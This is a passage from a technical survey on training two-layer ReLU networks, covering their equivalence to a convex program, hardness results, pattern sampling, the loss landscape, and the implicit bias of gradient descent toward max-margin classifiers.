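The penalty adds up the lengths of the vectors without squaring them, so it sets some whole vectors exactly to zero, as the $\ell_1$ penalty does with single coefficients. Statisticians call it the group lasso because it keeps or removes a whole group of variables at once. The program therefore fits a mixture of only a few of the possible linear models, each of which applies to one subset of the training points.

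To turn a solution into a network, we replace each non-zero vector by one neuron:

$$v_k^+\ \mapsto\ a=\sqrt{\|v_k^+\|},\quad w=\frac{v_k^+}{\sqrt{\|v_k^+\|}}\,;\qquad v_k^-\ \mapsto\ a=-\sqrt{\|v_k^-\|},\quad w=\frac{v_k^-}{\sqrt{\|v_k^-\|}}.$$

These neurons are balanced, so each one's weight decay is $\lambda$ times the length of its vector. The network needs one neuron for each non-zero vector. The smallest number of non-zero vectors in an optimal solution equals $m^*$, the smallest number of atoms in an optimal measure, which is at most $n$. So the network and the program have the same minimum for every width $m\ge m^*$.

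### The proof by merging neurons

Every solution of the program gives a network with the same objective, so a wide enough network can always do as well as the program. For the other direction, take any network and merge its neurons as follows:

1. Balance each neuron, so that its penalty is $\lambda|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$. This never raises the objective.
2. In each cone, take the neurons with positive output weights and let $v_k^+=\sum_j a_jw_j$ be their sum. Do the same for the neurons with negative output weights, using $|a_j|$, to get $v_k^-$. A neuron on the boundary between two cones can go into either.

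The new vectors lie in their cones, because sums of vectors in a cone stay there. The predictions on the training data don't change, because the ReLU is linear within a cone:

$$\sum_j a_j\max(0,Xw_j)=\sum_j a_jD_kXw_j=D_kX\,v_k^+ .$$

The penalty doesn't increase, by the triangle inequality:

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_jw_j\Big\|\le\sum_j a_j\|w_j\| .$$

The program's minimum is therefore no higher than the objective of any network, and it equals the minimum over networks. The argument also works for measures, with integrals in place of the sums, so the finite program has the same minimum as the convex problem over all measures on the sphere. Merging leaves the predictions unchanged, so the loss can be any convex function of them.

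Merging neurons can change the function between the training points. In the four-point example of the previous section, the two kinks that merged into one belong to neurons that are active on only the last two points, and so lie in the same cone.

Pilanci and Ergen's proof used convex duality. The dual problem has one variable per training point, but it also has one constraint for every direction on the sphere, the same constraint that dual certificates must satisfy. They divided the directions among the $P$ cones. Within each cone, the constraint concerns the maximum of a linear function, so they could replace it with a finite condition. Taking the dual of this finite problem gave the program above. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang and Lacotte, 2020) soon proved the equivalence without duality and showed how to construct every optimal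 network from the program's solutions.

### Two inputs worked by hand

Suppose the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with no appended constant. Then $X$ is the identity matrix, and the four activation cones are the four quadrants of the plane. A neuron in the first quadrant is active on both inputs, and its outputs on them are its two weights times $a$.

If both labels are 1, one way to fit them is with a neuron for each input, at a total cost of 2. The two neurons have the same sign and lie on the edges of the first quadrant, so they can be merged into one neuron, $v=(1,0)+(0,1)=(1,1)$, with direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. It makes the same predictions at a cost of $\sqrt2$. This is optimal, because a unit-direction neuron with output weight 1 adds at most $\sqrt2$ to the sum of the predictions, and that sum must be 2, so the cost is at least $2/\sqrt2=\sqrt2$.

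With weight decay, a neuron of mass $c$ in this direction predicts $c/\sqrt2$ for both inputs. The objective is

$$\Big(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2+\lambda c=\frac12\big(\sqrt2-c\big)^2+\lambda c,$$

which is smallest at $c=\sqrt2-\lambda$, or at $c=0$ if $\lambda\ge\sqrt2$. Weight decay therefore leaves the direction unchanged and subtracts $\lambda$ from the mass.

If the labels are $1$ and $-1$, the optimal network has one neuron in each direction, with masses $1$ and $-1$ and an objective value of 2. No network that fits the labels can have a lower value, because the two predictions must differ by 2 and a unit-direction neuron changes their difference by at most 1 per unit of mass. The neurons can't merge because they have opposite signs. A single ReLU neuron with weights equal to their difference, $(1,-1)$, outputs 0 for the second input instead of $-1$. The linear function $(1,-1)\cdot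 x$ fits both labels, but the cone constraints exclude it because $(1,-1)$ lies outside the first quadrant. Without those constraints, this vector would be feasible with an objective value of $\sqrt2$, which no ReLU network that fits the labels can reach.

Ergen and Pilanci derive the same formulas for any number of orthogonal inputs of length 1. An optimal network needs at most two neurons, one for the positive labels and one for the negative labels. The absolute mass of each neuron is the Euclidean length of its vector of labels minus $\lambda$, or zero if $\lambda$ is larger than that length. For the labels $1$ and $-1$, both masses shrink to $1-\lambda$ in absolute value.

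### How close gradient descent comes

Knowing the exact optimum makes it possible to check whether ordinary training finds it. Pilanci and Ergen used the five inputs $-2,-1,0,1,2$ with labels $1,-1,1,1,-1$ and trained networks with 8, 15 and 50 neurons. They ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random part of the data, ten times at each width. At width 8, runs got stuck above the optimum, and more runs reached it as the width grew. An optimal network for five points needs at most five neurons, so even the 8-neuron network could represent an optimal solution, but SGD failed to find one in the stuck runs.

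For these data the program has only 10 patterns, 40 variables and 100 inequalities. The solver took 1.2 seconds, while SGD took 421 seconds. On 50 two-dimensional points with the hinge loss, the full program reached an objective of 0.0026 in 118 seconds. A version with only 50 random patterns reached 0.0028 in 1.5 seconds, while gradient training of 50 neurons reached 0.0032 in 890 seconds.

The largest problem in the main comparison used $n=106$ images from two classes of CIFAR-10, with $d=100$, and a network of 12 neurons. If these inputs are in general position, they have about $8\times10^{31}$ activation patterns, far too many to solve the full program. Pilanci and Ergen therefore solved programs with small selections of patterns and compared the results with ten SGD runs.

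| Method | Objective | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 12 neurons | 0.0042 | 62.75% | 625 s |
| Program with the trained network's patterns and some random ones | 0.0022 | 66.80% | 108 s |
| Program with the patterns of the untrained network | 0.0032 | 60.15% | 6 s |
| The same, plus patterns with the least certain entries flipped | 0.0032 | 60.20% | 12 s |

All three programs achieved lower objectives than SGD, but two of them also had lower test accuracy. The best one took its patterns from the network that SGD had trained, and it could use more neurons than that network had. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, point out that a program with two vectors per pattern allows twice as many neurons as patterns. A lower objective may therefore come from the extra neurons as well as from better optimisation.

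### The cost and the hardness results

With a standard interior-point solver, the cost of the full program is at most of order

$$d^3r^3\left(\frac{n}{r}\right)^{3r}.$$

For fixed rank, this bound is polynomial in the number of training points, but it grows exponentially with the rank. Doubling the number of points multiplies the bound by 64 at rank 2 and by about a billion at rank 10. Pilanci and Ergen suggest convolutional networks as an application, because each neuron takes only a small patch of the image as input. A $3\times3$ filter has nine weights, so the rank is at most 9 for an image of any size, but every patch then counts as a data point.

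Training is NP-hard if the input dimension can grow with the data. The convex program is consistent with this, since $P$ then grows exponentially. Bach's hardness result also concerns growing dimension. It applies to adding the best next neuron, which requires maximising $\sum_i g_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)$ over the sphere. This sum is linear in $u$ within each activation cone, so the search splits into $P$ convex problems, one per cone. For fixed rank, $P$ is polynomial in $n$.

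The difficulty of training also depends on the width. Zeger and Pilanci report that training without weight decay can be NP-hard even in a fixed dimension, but takes polynomial time once the number of neurons exceeds a critical width. The hard cases must be narrow networks, because $n$ neurons can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs, and the construction in the first section finds their weights directly.

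With weight decay, the critical width is $m^*$. Below it, the program gives only a lower bound on the network's objective. For example, suppose the two inputs above have labels $1$ and $-1$, and $\lambda=0.2$. The program's optimum is 0.36 and uses two neurons. The best objective with one neuron is 0.68, because a single neuron can fit only one of the labels. Finding the best narrow network would require limiting the number of non-zero vectors in the program, which isn't a convex constraint.

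High rank doesn't always make the problem hard. With the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a neuron with weight vector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ outputs $(0.71,\,0)$. The weight vector $(0.71,\,0)$ is shorter, gives the same outputs and lies in the first quadrant. Every other neuron can also be replaced by one in that quadrant whose weight vector is no longer than the original, so the program can be restricted to the cone of neurons that are active on all inputs. Ergen and Pilanci call such data spike-free. The program then has two vectors instead of $2P$, and solving it takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. They prove that Gaussian random inputs become spike-free with probability approaching 1 as the dimension grows and the number of points stays fixed. Such inputs have the maximum number of patterns, $2^n$, but nearly all of these patterns are unnecessary.

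### Sampling the patterns

For most data of high rank, the practical alternative is to draw random weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution, record their activation patterns and solve the program with only these patterns. The result is still a valid network, so its objective is an upper bound on the true minimum. If the sample contains all the patterns of some optimal network, the result is optimal. The probability of drawing a pattern is proportional to the solid angle of its cone, so narrow cones are easy to miss.

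Zeger and Pilanci cite a guarantee that on the order of $P\log P$ samples are enough to find the global optimum with high probability. This is more than the number of patterns, $P$, so the guarantee helps only when $P$ is small. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a bound that is more useful in high dimensions, under assumptions on the data. In Zeger and Pilanci's summary, about $(n/d)\log n$ patterns are enough to come within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the optimal objective. For $n=1000$, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 2.6, so the guarantee still allows an objective several times the optimum.

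The proof first compares the program with a version that has no cone constraints, then takes a random sample of that version. In the example with labels $1$ and $-1$, dropping the constraints lowered the objective from 2 to $\sqrt2$. If a cone has an interior, any vector is the difference of two vectors in the cone, just as $(1,-1)=(1,0)-(0,1)$. These two vectors may have to be much longer than the original if the cone is narrow, so the proof needs a bound on how narrow the cones are.

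Recent experiments show how much the choice of patterns matters. Yin and Lesage-Landry trained networks with 100 neurons by SGD on five regression data sets, ten times each, and then solved the convex program with the patterns of the trained network, keeping each neuron's sign. The trained network is a feasible solution of this program, so solving it can't increase the objective. The average decrease ranged from 1.6% to 23.7% across the data sets. When they instead kept a random half of the patterns and allowed both signs for each, the objective fell by 14% on one data set but rose by 76% on another.

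### Stationary points and local minima

The program also describes the points where training a finite network can stop. The ReLU has a kink, so the loss doesn't have a gradient everywhere. A point is Clarke stationary if zero is a weighted average of the limits of gradients at nearby points. Wang and Lacotte show that the Clarke stationary points SGD finds correspond to global optima of a program with only some of the patterns. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) states this for every Clarke stationary point of a network with $m$ neurons, using a program with $m$ patterns.

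The two-neuron network that got stuck in the example with inputs $x=\pm1$ is such a point. The program with only its two patterns, one for each input, has the same minimum of about 0.263, so training had found the best network with these patterns. The network had no neuron active on both inputs.

This stationary point isn't a local minimum. The two neurons end up on the boundary of the missing cone, and moving either one slightly north, into that cone, lowers the objective. Gradient flow never makes this move because it approaches the boundary from the other side, where the objective is flat.

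The correspondence implies that the neurons of all stationary networks point in directions from one finite list, which depends on the data and on $\lambda$. This is because there are finitely many ways to choose $m$ patterns out of $P$, and *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) shows that each choice gives a program with a fixed set of optimal directions.

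Zeger and Pilanci cite a theorem by Haeffele and Vidal that a local minimum is global if one of its neurons has all weights equal to zero. If the network were not globally optimal, there would be a unit direction in which a neuron's correlation with the residuals exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value. Growing the zero neuron slightly in that direction would lower the objective, which is impossible at a local minimum.

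Haeffele and Vidal also prove that a network with at least $n$ neurons always has a path to a global minimum along which the objective never rises. Wang and Lacotte construct such paths explicitly and determine how wide the network must be for the landscape to have no spurious valleys, which are regions from which no such path leads to a global minimum. But the path may have flat stretches where following the gradient doesn't help, and finding the path can be NP-hard. This is how SGD could get stuck in the five-point experiment with 8 neurons even though such a path existed.

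Wang and Lacotte also give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking whether a given network is a global minimum. Ergen and Pilanci note that even checking the dual constraint is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, the algorithm can run in polynomial time only when the rank of the data is fixed.

The global minima become connected as the width grows. For the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels $1$ and $-1$, there are two optimal networks of width 2, which differ only in the order of their neurons, and no path of optimal networks joins them. With a third neuron, mass can move gradually from one neuron to the spare one without changing the function or the penalty, as long as both have the same direction and sign. A few such transfers swap the two original neurons. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) analyses this connectivity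 for networks with one-dimensional input. In that setting the convex program has a single solution, and the optimal networks differ only in how they divide it among neurons.

### Applications in 2026

Yin and Lesage-Landry use the program to train networks that are robust to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. They try to keep the Lipschitz constant small, which is the largest change in output per unit change in input. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they penalise an upper bound from a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraints involve matrices.

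Under this penalty the merging argument can fail, because replacing two neurons in the same cone by their sum may raise the bound. Yin and Lesage-Landry therefore allow several neurons per pattern. They start from a trained network and fix its activation patterns, its output weights and some auxiliary variables of the bound. Finding the best input weights is then a convex problem, and the trained network is a feasible solution. Updating the auxiliary variables and solving again can only lower the objective further.

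On the same five data sets, this lowered the objective by an average of 3.7% to 7.5% compared with an existing method for the same penalty. With a random half of the patterns, the objective was 4% to 109% higher than with the existing method. For some combinations of data set and starting network, the full method also had the lowest median error at all three attack strengths tested, including no attack. It doesn't guarantee a global optimum, because the patterns still come from the starting network.

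*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) applies the program to preference learning, which trains language models to give answers that people prefer. The usual methods adjust the language model's weights. Feng and Pilanci leave them unchanged and train a two-layer ReLU network on the model's internal features to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. They first solve a convex program with sampled patterns, then fix the input weights and retrain the output weights with a logistic loss, which is also a convex problem.

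They compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains the language model directly on pairs of answers. On a data set of tutoring conversations, the convex method needed about 18% as many arithmetic operations as DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. It ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, whereas DPO ran on a 40 GB data-centre card.

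A language model judged the answers against those of a reference model, with a correction for length. The convex method's win rate was 40.9% on the tutoring data and 27.6% on film reviews, compared with 40.7% and 21.8% for DPO. In a blind survey of four methods on the tutoring data, 107 people chose the convex method 39.1% of the time and DPO 28.8% of the time.

The optimality guarantee covers only the small network on top of the language model. If the language model's features don't contain the information that separates good answers from bad ones, no choice of weights in the small network can recover it. Feng and Pilanci expect this problem with subtle differences of style in creative writing, and with tasks that require the model to generate text in a fundamentally different way.

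## Training without weight decay for classification (from 2020)

By 2018, theorists knew that if a hyperplane can separate two classes, training a linear classifier by gradient descent without weight decay turns its hyperplane until the gap between the classes is as wide as possible. The 2018 theorem of Chizat and Bach did not cover this case for two-layer ReLU networks, because it assumes that the flow converges, and with the usual classification loss the weights grow without limit. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020), Chizat and Bach used this growth to prove that an infinitely wide network approaches the classifier with the largest margin for its variation norm, provided that the initial neurons cover all directions and training converges in a weaker sense.

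### Weights that never stop growing

With labels $y_i=\pm1$, the network predicts the sign of $f(x)$. The logistic loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\right).$$

Each term of the loss is positive and approaches zero only as $y_if(x_i)$ goes to infinity. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, doubling all its weights quadruples its outputs and lowers every term. The loss therefore has no minimum at finite weights, and gradient flow keeps enlarging them. Their scale doesn't affect the signs of the outputs, so the classification depends only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ of the vector of all weights.

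The margin of a classifier is the smallest of the numbers $y_if(x_i)$. It is positive if every training point is on the correct side, but it also grows with the weights, so a fair comparison has to fix their size. For measures, this gives the max-margin problem

$$\gamma_1=\max_{\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le1}\;\min_i\; y_if_\mu(x_i).$$

The problem is convex. It is equivalent to finding the measure $\mu$ of least total mass that satisfies $y_if_\mu(x_i)\ge1$ for every $i$, and that least mass is $1/\gamma_1$.

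In the two-point example, with $x=\pm1$ and both labels 1, one unit of mass at north achieves the maximum margin of 1. The network for $|x|$, scaled down to total mass 1, has margin $\frac12$. Tilting its two neurons upwards to $(\pm1,1)/\sqrt2$ raises the margin to 0.71.

### Convergence to a stationary direction

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied finite networks of any depth whose outputs scale with a fixed power of the weights. For a two-layer ReLU network the power is 2, provided any biases are weights on a constant input. They assume that training has already brought the loss low enough that the network classifies every training point correctly.

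Their argument is shortest for the exponential loss, $\ell=\sum_ie^{-q_i}$ with $q_i=y_if(x_i)$, which behaves like the logistic loss when the $q_i$ are large. Write $s=\|\theta\|$ and $\hat\theta=\theta/s$, and define a smoothed margin

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\ell)}{s^2}.$$

It differs from the normalised margin, $\min_iq_i/s^2$, by at most $\log n/s^2$. The proof that it never falls has three steps:

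1. Because outputs scale with the square of the weights, $\theta\cdot\nabla q_i=2q_i$. The norm therefore grows according to $s\,\frac{ds}{dt}=2\sum_ie^{-q_i}q_i\ge2\ell\log(1/\ell)$.
2. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. This splits into a part from growth and a part from turning: $-\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\left(\frac{ds}{dt}\right)^2+s^2\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\right\|^2$.
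3. Dividing the second equation by $s\,\frac{ds}{dt}$ and using the first gives

$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\log s}\;\ge\;2\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\log s}\right\|^2.$$

So any turning of the weights raises the smoothed margin. The margin is bounded while $\log s$ goes to infinity, which means that there must be ever later moments at which the direction hardly changes. At those moments $\theta$ is nearly a combination of the gradients $\nabla q_i$ with non-negative coefficients, and the coefficients are negligible except at the points with the smallest $q_i$. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a minimum, for the problem

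$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge1\text{ for all }i.$$

Lyu and Li prove that every limit of the normalised weights points towards a KKT point of this problem. If the network is wide enough, the best solution corresponds to the max-margin measure. But the constraints aren't convex in the weights, so a KKT point can be much worse than the best solution.

Lyu and Li's theorem also left open whether the weights settle on a single direction. They give an example of a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that this can't happen for networks built from standard layers such as the ReLU, because the path of the normalised weights has finite length.

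Ji and Telgarsky also show that, under certain assumptions, finite-width networks whose neurons compute the square of a ReLU come close to the global maximum. They assume that at some time every neuron is within $\varepsilon$ of its final direction, and every point on the sphere is within $\varepsilon$ of both a positive neuron and a negative one. If the inputs have length at most 1, the final margin is then within $4\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Covering the sphere this finely takes a number of neurons exponential in the dimension, and the theorem does not guarantee that training preserves the cover.

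### The theorem for infinitely wide networks

Chizat and Bach avoid the poor KKT points by working with infinitely many neurons. They follow the flow of measures from their earlier work, project it onto the sphere and divide by the total mass. The theorem assumes that:

- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. It need not be convex.
- A neuron's output scales with the square of its weights and is differentiable in them, with a gradient that doesn't change too abruptly. The squared ReLU with a fixed sign qualifies.
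- The initial neurons cover every direction.
- The normalised measure converges.
- The normalised loss gradient converges. For the exponential loss, this gradient consists of the shares $c_i=e^{-q_i}/\sum_ke^{-q_k}$ that the training points contribute to the loss.

The limit then solves the convex max-margin problem.

The proof checks two optimality conditions. In the notation for the ReLU, let

$$g(u)=\sum_{i=1}^nc_iy_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i).$$

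For any shares $c_i$ that add up to 1 and any measure $\mu$ of mass at most 1, the smallest margin is at most the weighted average $\sum_ic_iy_if_\mu(x_i)=\int g\,d\mu$, which is at most $\max|g|$. Both inequalities are equalities if the $c_i$ are positive only at points with the smallest margin and $\mu$ has mass only where $|g|$ is largest, with the same sign as $g$ there. In that case no other measure of mass at most 1 has a larger smallest margin, and $g/\max|g|$ is a dual certificate.

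Training meets both conditions through exponential growth. To keep the exponents simple, the proof uses training on the logarithm of the loss, which follows the same path as training on the loss itself, but faster.

1. The limit of $|g|$ has a maximum $M>0$. Consider the neurons whose directions and signs give a value of at least $M-v$, for some small $v$. As in the 2018 proof, this region always contains some neurons, and late in training none of them leaves it. Their mass grows exponentially, so the total mass goes to infinity.
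2. The differences between the $q_i$ grow along with the total mass. If a point's normalised margin stays above the smallest one by $\delta$, its share of the loss shrinks like $e^{-\delta\cdot\text{mass}}$. Only points with the smallest margin keep a positive share.
3. Mass in the region from step 1 eventually grows at a rate proportional to at least $M-2v$. Where the limit is below $M-4v$, the rate is at most $M-3v$ times the same constant, so that mass becomes a vanishing fraction of the total. Since $v$ can be as small as we like, the limiting measure has mass only where $|g|=M$.

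In 2018, Chizat and Bach used such growth only to rule out a bad limit. Here the growth never stops, and the outcome depends on which neurons grow fastest. In the two-point example with equal shares, $g$ is 1 at north and 0.71 at the diagonal directions $(\pm1,1)/\sqrt2$, so on the faster clock $\tau$, mass at north grows like $e^{2\tau}$ and mass at the diagonals like $e^{1.41\tau}$.

For finite networks, the theorem implies that the margin approaches $\gamma_1$ as the width and the training time go to infinity, in either order. The covering assumption is essential because a flow that starts from a single atom remains a single atom, which usually isn't optimal.

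The convergence assumptions remain unproved. Ji and Telgarsky point out that their own convergence proof doesn't justify them, because it applies only to finite width. The 2026 theorem of Petit and colleagues covers the cross-entropy loss, which generalises the logistic loss to several classes, but again only for a flow that converges without normalisation. If the network can separate the data, the loss has no minimiser for the flow to converge to, so the theorem applies only when the labels are noisy enough to prevent separation.

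### What is proved for the ReLU

The ReLU violates the differentiability assumption. Chizat and Bach prove a weaker theorem for it, which replaces the finite training set with a continuous input distribution of bounded density and requires the two classes to lie a positive distance apart. Each neuron starts with input weights of length 1 and output weight $\pm1$. The flow keeps these two magnitudes equal, which keeps the input weights away from zero, where the kink would be a problem.

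The theorem also assumes that $g$ converges together with its slope, and that its limit satisfies a technical regularity condition. Chizat and Bach call this assumption "arguably too strong". It can fail if the loss concentrates on isolated inputs, because $g$ then has kinks. This is normal with a finite training set, so for ordinary ReLU training the max-margin result is an extrapolation supported by experiments.

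### Training only the output layer

If the input weights stay at their random initial values, the network is a linear model and the known theory applies. Training only the output weights, from zero, maximises the margin for a fixed sum of their squares. As the width grows, the solution approaches that of

$$\gamma_2=\max_{\|f\|_{\mathcal F_2}\le1}\;\min_i\;y_if(x_i),$$

where $\|f\|_{\mathcal F_2}$ is the kernel norm. This is a support vector machine, a standard method of classification with kernels. Since the kernel norm is never smaller than the variation norm, $\gamma_2\le\gamma_1$. In the two-point example $\gamma_2$ is about 0.57, and the optimal function is a multiple of the smooth bowl from the comparison of the two norms.

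The difference comes from how neurons grow. When both layers are trained, the mass in each direction grows in proportion to the mass already there, so the best directions end up with most of it. When only the output weights are trained, each grows at a rate that doesn't depend on its size, so every somewhat useful neuron keeps a substantial share of the total weight.

A single training run can show both kinds of bias. When Chizat and Bach trained both layers from very large initial weights (standard deviation 40), the classifier first approached the max-margin solution of a kernel method, as expected in the kernel regime. With further training, it left that solution and moved to the max-margin solution for the variation norm.

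### Labels that depend on few directions

A large margin is useful because it bounds the error on new data. With probability close to 1, the error rate is at most of order $1/(\gamma_1\sqrt n)$, plus smaller terms. To find out when $\gamma_1$ is large, Chizat and Bach project the inputs onto an $r$-dimensional subspace, chosen to keep the two classes as far apart as possible. Call their distance after projection $\Delta$, and suppose that all inputs have length at most $R$. The bound on the error rate is then

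$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac R\Delta\right)^{\frac{r+3}{2-\varepsilon}}+\text{smaller terms},$$

for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, with a constant $C$ that depends on $r$ and $\varepsilon$. (The distance in the training sample must be at least $\Delta$. The printed theorem has this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof uses it correctly.) For the kernel norm the same bound holds only with $r$ equal to the full number of real inputs.

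The proof constructs a function of the projected input that equals 2 on one class and $-2$ on the other, with slope at most $4/\Delta$. It then uses Bach's approximation results to bound the norm of a network close to this function. For the variation norm, the bound depends on $r$ but not on the number of irrelevant inputs. If two directions out of 15 determine the label, halving $\Delta$ multiplies the main term of the bound by about 6 for the variation norm and about 500 for the kernel norm.

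The experiments used data of this kind and ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons. The first two coordinates came from nine small discs arranged in a square grid, each with a random label, and the other coordinates were noise. Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using 15 coordinates with various sample sizes and 256 samples with various numbers of coordinates. Training both layers gave lower average test error over 20 runs. With two coordinates, training both layers produced decision boundaries made of straight segments, whereas training only the output layer produced smooth curves.

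The bound is much too loose to predict these error rates. With 15 inputs and 256 samples, $R$ is about 1.9 and $\Delta$ is at least $\frac18$. Even if $C$ were 1, the main term would be about 59, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound does explain why noise coordinates hurt the kernel method more.

### Finite networks that miss the largest margin

In the two-point example, training that starts from the network for $|x|$ still gets stuck without weight decay. The two inputs are orthogonal, so a neuron that moves only along one of them never becomes active on the other. The neurons approach the diagonal directions, which form a KKT point where the normalised margin is 71% of the maximum.

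Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, prove that such failures can happen from random initial weights. Their inputs are $(1,\frac14)$ and $(-1,\frac14)$, both with label 1, and the network has two neurons. Suppose one neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the other starts active on neither, so it never changes. The active neuron turns towards $(0,1)$, where it needs a mass of 4 to output 1 on both inputs. Two neurons, one aligned with each input, would need a total mass of only 1.94.

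The limit isn't even a local optimum. As the active neuron grows, the idle neuron's share of the weights shrinks to zero. From this limit, we can lower the norm at the same margin by giving the idle neuron a little weight on one input, tilting the active neuron towards the other input and shrinking it slightly. The limit still satisfies the KKT conditions because they involve only first derivatives. A neuron's output is a product of its input and output weights, so its first derivative is zero when both are zero.

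The loss in margin can be arbitrarily large. With inputs $(\pm1,h)$, the north neuron needs a mass of $1/h$, while two aligned neurons never need more than 2. For $h=\frac14$ and Gaussian initial weights, the bad start has a probability of only about 0.6%. It requires that no neuron with a positive output weight is active on exactly one input, so it becomes exponentially unlikely as the network gets wider. But Vardi and colleagues construct a four-neuron example in which every neuron keeps non-zero weights and the limit still isn't a local optimum.

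They do prove that the limit is a local optimum under a stronger condition, that no training point lies on the kink of any neuron in the limiting network. Small changes to the weights then don't change any activation pattern, and with fixed patterns the max-margin problem is convex in the vectors $a_jw_j$. A different set of patterns may still allow a larger margin, so the limit need not be globally optimal.

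Drabik and colleagues' global guarantee for networks with a skip connection doesn't combine directly with Lyu and Li's theorem, which requires that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Doubling all the weights doubles the skip connection's output but quadruples the neurons' output, so no single power applies to the whole network.

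### Data that rule out the traps

Some data sets allow few bad limits. One example is orthogonally separable data, where inputs with the same label always have a positive inner product and inputs with different labels never do. The max-margin measure then has two atoms, one for each class. The positive neuron is the shortest vector $v$ with $v\cdot x_i\ge1$ on all the positive points. It is a non-negative combination of the positive inputs, so it is inactive on the negative points.

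Training also tends towards this solution. If a neuron with a positive output weight is active on at least one positive point, each small step raises its input on every positive point and never raises it on a negative one. The neuron therefore moves towards the optimal neuron's activation pattern. In the two-point example, the inner product of the two points is zero, which is why the east neuron could get stuck. With inputs at $x=\pm0.9$ it is 0.19, so the east neuron eventually becomes active on both points, and the network for $|x|$ trains to the max-margin classifier.

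Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, study nearly orthogonal data, where the inner products between different inputs are smaller than the squared lengths by a factor of at least a constant times $n$, the number of inputs. Random inputs satisfy this only if the dimension is larger than about $n^2$, so 100 inputs need more than about 10,000 dimensions. However, the theorems cover gradient descent with finite steps. Training changes only the input weights, and the output weights stay fixed, half positive and half negative.

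Kou and colleagues prove that the loss falls like $1/t$ and that all training points end up with the same normalised margin. They also measure how closely the neurons of each sign align, using the stable rank of those neurons' weight matrix, which is 1 if they all lie on one line. For the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where the ReLU is zero, the stable rank converges to 1. For the ReLU, they prove only that it stays below a constant, and on exactly orthogonal data it converges to about 2.

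The value 2 comes from the same trap as in the two-point example. On orthogonal inputs, a neuron that starts inactive on a point of its own class never becomes active there, so each neuron learns a random half of its class. If every neuron learned its whole class, the network would need half the squared norm for the same margin. The output weights are fixed here. If they were trained too, neurons active on more of their class would grow faster and could dominate the network.

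### How long training takes

Chizat and Bach give no rate for training both layers, even at infinite width. They prove rates for two simpler cases, using step sizes that grow as the loss falls. When only the output weights are trained, the best margin after $t$ steps is within order $1/\sqrt t$ of the largest that the random features allow. When the neurons change in size but not in direction, the gap is of order $\log t/\sqrt t$. Training in the second case maximises the variation-norm margin, but only over the initial directions, and in high dimensions a good approximation can take exponentially many of them.

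With ordinary gradient flow, the margin can improve extremely slowly. Lyu and Li prove that for a two-layer network the loss falls like $1/(t\log t)$ and the norm of the weights grows like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the total mass grows only like $\log t$. In the two-point example, once most of the mass is at north, halving the small fraction left at the diagonals requires the total mass to grow about elevenfold. If the total mass starts growing from its value at time $t$, this takes until roughly time $t^{11}$.

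Larger steps increase the normalised margin faster. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, and the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves convergence rates for mirror flow, a family of methods that apply the gradient to a transformed copy of the weights. Ordinary gradient flow is the special case without a transformation. Different transformations can lead to the same max-margin solution or to very different ones, with few or many active neurons. Convergence is exponentially slow for some transformations.

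## Training without weight decay for regression (from 2021)

By 2020, theorists knew which solution gradient descent finds without weight decay in linear regression and, under some assumptions, in classification with wide two-layer networks, where it maximises the margin for the variation norm. For regression with ReLU networks, they looked for a function of the weights, such as their norm, that training minimises among all networks that fit the data. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that no such function is exact for all data sets, even with a single neuron. Later papers study which data and initial weights lead gradient flow to the minimum-norm interpolator.

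Initialisation matters more in regression than in classification. With the logistic loss, the weights keep growing, so training can move from an early solution to a better one, whereas with the squared loss, training stops as soon as the network fits the labels.

### One neuron without an exact rule

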